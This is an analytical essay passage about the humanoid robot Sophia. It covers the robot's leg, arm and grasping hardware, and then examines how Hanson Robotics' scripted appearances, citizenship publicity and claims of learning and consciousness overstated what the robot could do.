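Work on legs began in 2017. Korosec (2018) reported in *Sophia the Citizen Robot Is Learning to Walk* on 8 January 2018 that Hanson Robotics was giving Sophia the body of DRC-HUBO, which won the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. The company's partners were Rainbow Robotics, a spin-off from the Korean laboratory behind the Hubo robots, and a robotics laboratory at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Hanson Robotics gives a slightly different account in the legs instalment of *The Making of Sophia*, where the basis is Jaemi-HUBO, a smaller and more sociable predecessor of DRC-HUBO.

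Each leg has six motors. Sensors measure the body's rotation and acceleration and the forces on the legs. The control software uses a model of the body to predict how a movement will affect the robot's balance, so it can adjust a step before the robot starts to fall.

At the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas that month, Sophia shuffled on boxy black legs. Complex (2018) gives the speed as 0.6 miles per hour, about a fifth of a person's walking speed. The company's post says Sophia can stay balanced on slopes and uneven ground, but in September 2018 Hanson claimed only up to two hours on "a smooth, flat surface". Hanson's claim is easier to believe, though neither comes with test results.

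Wheels are more practical than legs for events. The company started work on a rolling base after the legs, but doesn't say when it finished the first base. The Hanson Robotics FAQ describes a second version of both the legs and the base. The new base is battery-powered and remote-controlled, and runs on carpet and hard floors. In 2023 the FAQ listed automatic navigation as future work. A year later, Šura listed a self-guided base as an option.

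### Arms and hands

The first arms date from 2014, before Sophia, and one version was designed to deal baccarat, a casino card game. The robot had to deal up to six cards in less than half a minute. It was too slow at first. After the team tuned its movements, it averaged 25 seconds for six cards and drew and placed them with 99.5% accuracy. Hanson told Jewell that a hand took 18 seconds. He may have meant a four-card hand, which would take about 17 seconds at the same pace.

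This is probably the most convincing physical test of any Sophia hardware, because the task had a clear target and used certified casino equipment. It is also very narrow, since the cards were in known places, and the result doesn't show that the robot could pick up a cup.

The Sophia 2020 arms each had 14 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The fingertips had pressure sensors, and springs in the finger drives made the grip less rigid. The team used the arms for handshakes, rock paper scissors and drawing. To draw a face, the software removed the background from a photograph, turned the rest into lines and calculated the joint movements for each line. It kept the wrist weak as the pen came down to avoid jabbing the paper, then stiffened it to keep the lines straight.

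Picking up unfamiliar objects needs a different method. For every pixel in a depth image, a neural network estimates how well a grip centred there would work, and at what angle and width. The hand then tries the best grip. The arm controller paper gives success rates of 87% on unfamiliar objects, 92% on household objects that moved during the attempt and 90% in shifting clutter. It's unclear whether these results came from Sophia's hand. The team writes that it tested the method on a humanlike hand, but it also lists trying the current model on the robotic arm as a next step.

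*Open Arms* followed in 2022, with cheaper motors, shoulders that could shrug, and openly licensed designs. Hanson and colleagues report that the hand can lift a 600-gram bottle. Their headline figure of 92.4% is how often a new network picked a suitable grip in a standard set of photographs, not how often the hand lifted an object. A grip counted as correct if its angle was within 30 degrees of one that a human had marked and the two areas overlapped by more than a quarter. The network scored 91.1% on objects that were not in the training pictures.

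The team calls this state of the art, although its own comparison includes a network that scored 97.7%. That network took 117 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for the team's, and speed matters if an object is moving. A human operator wearing a headset and sensor gloves controlled the nursing robot's arms, so the robot's dexterity depended heavily on the operator.

By 2024, one onboard computer ran Sophia's main control software and another ran the neural networks for vision. The robot still couldn't look far to the side, because its chest camera covered 69 degrees and turning the neck beyond that range could tear the skin. The company was testing a movable waist so that Sophia could turn its upper body towards someone standing next to it.

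## How did Sophia's presentation differ from what it could do?

In 2017 Hanson took Sophia on The Tonight Show and told the host, Jimmy Fallon, that the robot used AI to see people, understand conversation and form relationships. Fallon asked whether that meant it was basically alive. Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." The Verge names the host as Jimmy Kimmel, but the exchange printed in Quartz is with Fallon.

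Hanson had already listed understanding among the robot's abilities before Fallon used the phrase, but his own chief scientist later said that Sophia's chatbot didn't really understand what was going on. Hanson deserves some leniency for the phrase itself, because it was Fallon's and they were on a comedy show, not at a scientific conference.

Hanson then turned the robot towards Fallon. It called The Tonight Show its favourite show, told a corny joke, said it was getting laughs and suggested that it should host instead. Quartz writes that Sophia was "being handed the lines", but also that the chatbot was probably running. Both can be true, because the chatbot mostly delivers prewritten lines too. It is unclear whether someone had fixed the order of the lines beforehand or the software picked each one after hearing Fallon. The remark about laughs doesn't settle this, because a writer could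 have predicted that the audience would laugh.

### A panellist with a script

UN News' *A robot's 'father' discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017) describes Hanson and Sophia as panellists at a United Nations meeting that October on "the future of everything". Goertzel explained in Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* that the robot gave its United Nations speech from a pre-programmed script, whereas people expect a panellist to respond to the others.

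Hanson told UN News that Sophia could help in factories and in search and rescue, and "can go in to comfort someone who is hurt". At the time, Sophia had not yet walked in public. Hanson may have meant later machines, since he began with "robots like Sophia", but a reader could easily miss that because he soon switched to "she".

In 2018 the robot also held a nine-minute dialogue with Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, at a forum on the government's smart city plans. When Lam asked for its favourite part of the plan, it named the measures to attract venture capital and to promote technology parks such as Science Park, its "home base", where Hanson Robotics has its offices. If the company's writers prepared that answer, as seems likely for such a specific question, the company was praising policies that could benefit it. The South China Morning Post credited the robot in its headline,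 *Robot Sophia tells leader Carrie Lam how Hong Kong can succeed*.

Sophia's most notorious line, "Okay, I want to destroy humans", also had a human author. According to Riccio, Audrey Brown wrote it in the early days, along with several similar remarks, to attract the media, and it worked. In later scripts, the robot complains about the questions that followed. In a rehearsed 2017 conversation with Arnold Schwarzenegger, it grumbles that everybody asks whether it will destroy the world. At a 2018 summit in Beijing, it answers a similar question with "Oh, that question again!" and a scripted smile.

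The company's writers had therefore written both the threat and the lines expressing weariness at hearing about it. The threat has been better remembered. Ten years after the robot's debut, *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are* (Baterna, 2026) still cited it as an example of technology turning evil, without mentioning a writer.

### What did Saudi citizenship mean?

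Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship in late October 2017 at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh. Hanson Robotics says in its FAQ that the announcement surprised the company and that it now uses the attention to argue for human rights, including better treatment of women in the region. In November the company told Quartz that it was still waiting for formal documents and for a discussion of what citizenship means for a robot.

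After the 2018 forum with Lam, Sophia told the South China Morning Post, "I don't technically have citizenship". The robot's remark is weak evidence of its legal status, but it is consistent with the missing paperwork. The company's profile page, Hanson Robotics' *Sophia*, nevertheless calls it "the world's first robot citizen".

It isn't clear what the citizen would be. A company spokesperson told Quartz that Sophia is the "holistic entity and concept", not the code or the hardware alone, so a second identical robot would have no separate identity. On that view, the citizen is presumably all the Sophias together rather than an individual.

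Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics of AI, told The Verge that the citizenship stunt was "obviously bullshit" and asked how it would affect people to think "you can have a citizen that you can buy". Making Sophia more capable wouldn't resolve this objection, because it would still be a product and people could own as many citizens as they could afford. Goertzel himself gave The Verge a related example, in which someone 3D-prints robots with voting rights and programs them all to vote the same way.

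Goertzel still disagreed with Bryson. He thought the decision showed that Saudi Arabia wanted to be more progressive, and said that robot rights there seemed to be correlated with improvements in human rights, such as letting women drive. The Verge replied that the country still punished homosexuality with death and kept migrant workers in slave-like conditions. Also, a couple of reforms around the same time as a publicity event don't show that the event contributed to them.

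When people objected that Sophia wasn't intelligent enough, Goertzel asked how intelligent a citizen has to be. Countries don't set an intelligence threshold for citizenship, and even a newborn baby can qualify, though the question is a reasonable one for philosophers. The Next Web's *When you wish upon an algorithm* (2018) told the story as *Pinocchio*, with Hanson and Goertzel as Geppetto.

### Does Sophia learn from every mistake?

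The company's FAQ claims that Sophia "learns from every mistake that she makes, unlike the rest of us!" To learn from a mistake, a program needs some signal that it has made one. When Edwards asked the robot how it learned things, it asked him about Bitcoin. His puzzlement was the only signal of a mistake, and nothing in the published accounts of the chatbot suggests that it could use that signal. A writer could read the transcript afterwards and add a better rule, but the writer would be the one who had learned from the mistake.

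The neural networks improve by correcting errors during training, when people supply the right answers. Riccio also describes repeated words entering the database, which is learning of a sort, but from repetition rather than error. Neither process comes close to learning from "every mistake".

The same FAQ says, "Astoundingly, Sophia knows when to use the appropriate expressions without being programmed". But people prepared the expressions that the robot plays back and programmed it to answer an emotion with the same emotion. Only the classification step happens "without being programmed", in that nobody wrote a rule for what a sad face looks like. The emotion network that does this step often got it wrong.

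On the profile page, Hanson Robotics goes further and has the robot say that it "may even have a rudimentary form of consciousness". The claim is based on a test using Phi, a measure devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, but the page doesn't give the value. Phi is meant to capture how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. A high value is evidence of consciousness only if one accepts Tononi's theory, which many scientists don't.

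The company's most candid published statement about Sophia comes right after the consciousness claim: "no AI is nearly as smart as a human, not even mine". The company then explains that writers script some of the interactions and that people help steer them. Apart from the consciousness claim, the full page gives readers a fair idea of how the robot works.

### LeCun's charge and Goertzel's answer

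Business Insider ran another interview with Sophia in December 2017. On 4 January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, shared it on Twitter and commented, "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic". He proposed the names "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and told the publication that it was complicit in a scam. Business Insider reported the accusation in an article that had its latest interview with Sophia embedded at the bottom.

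LeCun's names for Sophia mean different things. "Wizard of Oz" implies a hidden person working the controls, which is wrong for the chatbot, where software picks the reply. A Potemkin village is a false front with nothing behind it, which describes a scripted speech quite well if the audience believes the robot is composing it. I'd describe the chatbot less harshly than LeCun did, because it was a working program, though a much simpler one than Sophia's face led people to expect.

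The robot's Twitter account replied that it was "a bit hurt", was still learning, and did not pretend to be what it was not. A human wrote that reply, as The Verge's *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out. LeCun answered in a Facebook post, which The Daily Dot also reproduces, that Sophia had no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says".

This tweet is harder to defend than anything the robot said on stage, because no camera, chatbot or reasoning program had any part in it and it answered a factual criticism with invented hurt feelings. The Verge quotes a user who asked whether Sophia or someone at Hanson Robotics wrote the tweets. When another user asked if the question was serious, the first replied that Sophia had talked about Elon Musk's tweets in an interview, "so why not?" That was a sensible inference from what the company had shown the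 public.

One user's confusion doesn't show how common it was, but The Verge complained more broadly that people needed a better grasp of what AI could and couldn't do, and that Sophia was doing more harm than good. In a commentary for Fortune (2017), Kriti Sharma wrote that scaring people with talk of an inevitable robot takeover makes life harder for everyone, including those who might benefit from useful AI. Brown's line about destroying humans is a good example of what Sharma meant.

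Goertzel told Business Insider that Sophia's software wasn't human-level intelligence, but that nothing at Facebook or Google was either, and that LeCun was treating his own kind of narrow AI as the only real kind. He has a point about the label, since rule-based programs and logic engines have been part of AI since its early days. But LeCun's main complaint was that people were being deceived, and this doesn't answer it. Goertzel also accused Facebook of manipulating its users, which Business Insider called something of an exaggeration. That doesn't answer the complaint either, because Hanson Robotics could also be misleading people even if Facebook is.

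By 2020 he was more sympathetic. He told AI Podcast Clips with Lex Fridman that without his ties to Hanson he would probably have been very annoyed at first too, partly because people who think AGI already exists have less reason to fund anyone trying to build it.

In November 2017 he defended the overestimate by telling The Verge that he expected AGI within five to ten years, so "thinking we're already there is a smaller error than thinking we'll never get there". Even if his forecast was right, someone who took Sophia for an AGI in 2017 would still have been wrong about Sophia, and might have trusted it with things it couldn't do. His comparison also leaves out the option of telling people that AGI might be near but that Sophia isn't one.

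Goertzel's claim about the engineering is better supported. He called Sophia "absolutely cutting-edge" in how it integrated perception, action and dialogue. Andrew Spielberg, then a doctoral student at MIT, partly agreed, telling Quartz that the robot's biggest contribution was probably getting many human-like components to work together, although others had done each part better. Disney's mechanical Abraham Lincoln, for instance, had less jarring facial expressions. This is consistent with the code's reviewers calling Sophia a chatbot with a face, because connecting the face to the chatbot takes real work.

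"Cutting-edge" still seems too strong. Goertzel told the podcast that his team had built Sophia's software as a "walking skeleton", a programmer's term for a system that starts with a simple version of every part and is then improved piece by piece. This is a sound way to build a robot, but it means the parts started out basic.

### Is it fiction?

Hanson Robotics also defends Sophia's presentation as art. It describes Sophia as partly a "human-crafted science fiction character", and Hanson told Riccio that the robot was "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". He thought Sophia couldn't convey a greater truth about the future if it were limited to what present robots are. People don't consider actors liars for speaking someone else's lines, and Riccio argues that a robot's audience suspends its disbelief in much the same way.

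Theatregoers know they are watching a performance, but Sophia's audiences met it at the United Nations, in news interviews and at a NATO event in March 2018, where people normally mean what they say. At the NATO event, it told senior officers that AI could help them analyse data and make better decisions. The company adds to the confusion by describing the robot as fiction "in some ways" and "real science" in others. Readers have to guess which of the company's claims are fiction and which are science, including the one about rudimentary consciousness.

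### Would telling the audience help?

Goertzel says he pushed the company to be more open. Hanson didn't much mind, but predicted that openness would make no difference, because people want the illusion and won't care how it works. Goertzel came to agree. He said that people who talk to Sophia credit it with more agency and consciousness than it has, even after hearing an explanation on stage.

He tells a story about the company's Philip K. Dick robot, which his friend Stefan Bugaj once operated from another room in Austin, Texas. The team invited people to talk to Dick without mentioning an operator, then took them to the back room to meet Bugaj. The visitors still believed they had been talking to Dick. They said that Bugaj might have been typing, but that Dick's spirit was animating his mind.

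This story is weak evidence that disclosure fails. Goertzel doesn't say how many people took part, and the team told them that a man had typed the words only after they had enjoyed the conversation. More importantly, Goertzel says the visitors were willing to accept this. They added a supernatural explanation, but the disclosure worked on the point that matters here, because nobody came away thinking that the machine had composed the words.

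Feeling a connection with Sophia is different from holding a false belief about it, so disclosure doesn't need to correct that feeling. The photographer Giulio Di Sturco, who had spent time with Sophia in the lab, told National Geographic that for him "she was not human, but there was kind of a connection". The Loving AI studies measured love and mood, so they don't show what participants thought the robot could do. A better way to test this would be to tell half of an audience which mode was running, then ask everyone who they thought had composed the answers.

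Goertzel is right that he disclosed the three modes, which he described in his H+ Magazine article and in a television special. He argues that the public knows more about how Sophia works than about how Facebook's AI does. But someone who knew about all three modes would still not know which one was behind the interview they were watching. Even Goertzel says he can't tell within three or four minutes, and Quartz, which had interviewed him about this, could say only that the chatbot was "likely" running when Sophia talked with Fallon.

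The staff operating the robot would normally know which words were scripted. A presenter could take a few seconds to say, "Our writers prepared this speech, and the software will choose its own answers to your questions", and a broadcaster could put the same thing in a caption. People might still like Sophia or imagine a mind behind the face, but they would know who was responsible for the words.

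Goertzel doubts that the misunderstanding always matters. He asks whether it's really bad if a COVID patient responds better to a warm robot face while overestimating its compassion. Perhaps it isn't if the robot only provides comfort, but it would be if the patient described a new symptom and assumed that the robot had understood and would tell a nurse. Goertzel's own example of a bad use is a human-looking robot that scams people as a door-to-door salesman. Hanson Robotics isn't running a scam, but it does offer Sophia's character to brands for marketing campaigns, where the mistaken belief that the robot has its own opinions is commercially valuable.

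### The Hong Kong concert of 2026

On 29 April 2026 Sophia sang three original songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at the East Kowloon Cultural Centre. Business Today's *Sophia Robot Performs Live With Orchestra In Hong Kong AI Concert* (2026) wrote that the robot had "made history". The concert was Sophia's first classical performance, but Riccio describes it singing a Björk song at a Hong Kong festival in 2016, with its lips slightly out of sync.

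The organiser, Hong Kong Baptist University, published two accounts. *HKBU Symphony Orchestra utilises AI and art tech to redefine live music* (2026) came out the next day, and *HKBU Symphony Orchestra creates an immersive live music experience through transdisciplinary innovation* (2026) followed a month later. The first calls Sophia an "embodied humanoid soloist" and specifies that the AI visuals for a Vivaldi piece were generated in real time and that a video game segment used live gameplay. But neither account says whether Sophia's singing was live or prerecorded, or who wrote what the robot said.

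Hanson Robotics explained in its 2020 announcement *Cereproc's Technology Enhances Sophia's Voice Through Human-Centered AI* that Sophia could sing a new passage by copying prerecorded audio or by mimicking a person singing in real time. In both cases, a human performance can supply the melody and phrasing, and a neural network turns it into Sophia's voice. The team may have used one of these methods in 2026, or something newer. Matthew Aylett, chief scientific officer of CereProc, which makes the voice, told DIGIT that the company's singing synthesiser "doesn't know what it's singing".

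In *Sophia the robot learns to sing*, Ho credits the robot with co-writing the songs it performed. Between songs, Sophia thanked its music coach, Jovanka von Wilsdorf, and told the crowd that one song dated from a time "when a close friend of ours was feeling very low". Sophia's music has mixed fact and fiction for years. *SophiaPop!* (Hanson, Storm and colleagues, 2020) described using neural networks to help develop the robot's songs, alongside a fictional story about its pop career, and listed "Sophia the Robot" as an author with its own email address. Co-writing could mean that a network suggested some of the lyrics, or it could be part of the story. The close friend sounds like either part of the story or a friend of the human songwriters.

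Johnny Poon, the conductor, told Ho that he discovered Sophia through a newspaper's video, in which he saw that it "could conduct intelligent conversation". Goertzel couldn't have told from such a video whether Sophia was using a script or a chatbot.

Critics can overestimate the robot too. In *This singing robot is exactly what we don't need*, the music broadcaster Cross attacked Sophia for saying it wanted to simulate emotional connection "as authentically as I can". He told it that it was only predicting what to do from millions of human songs. If a person wrote Sophia's statement and a human singer guided its voice, Cross gave the robot too much credit.
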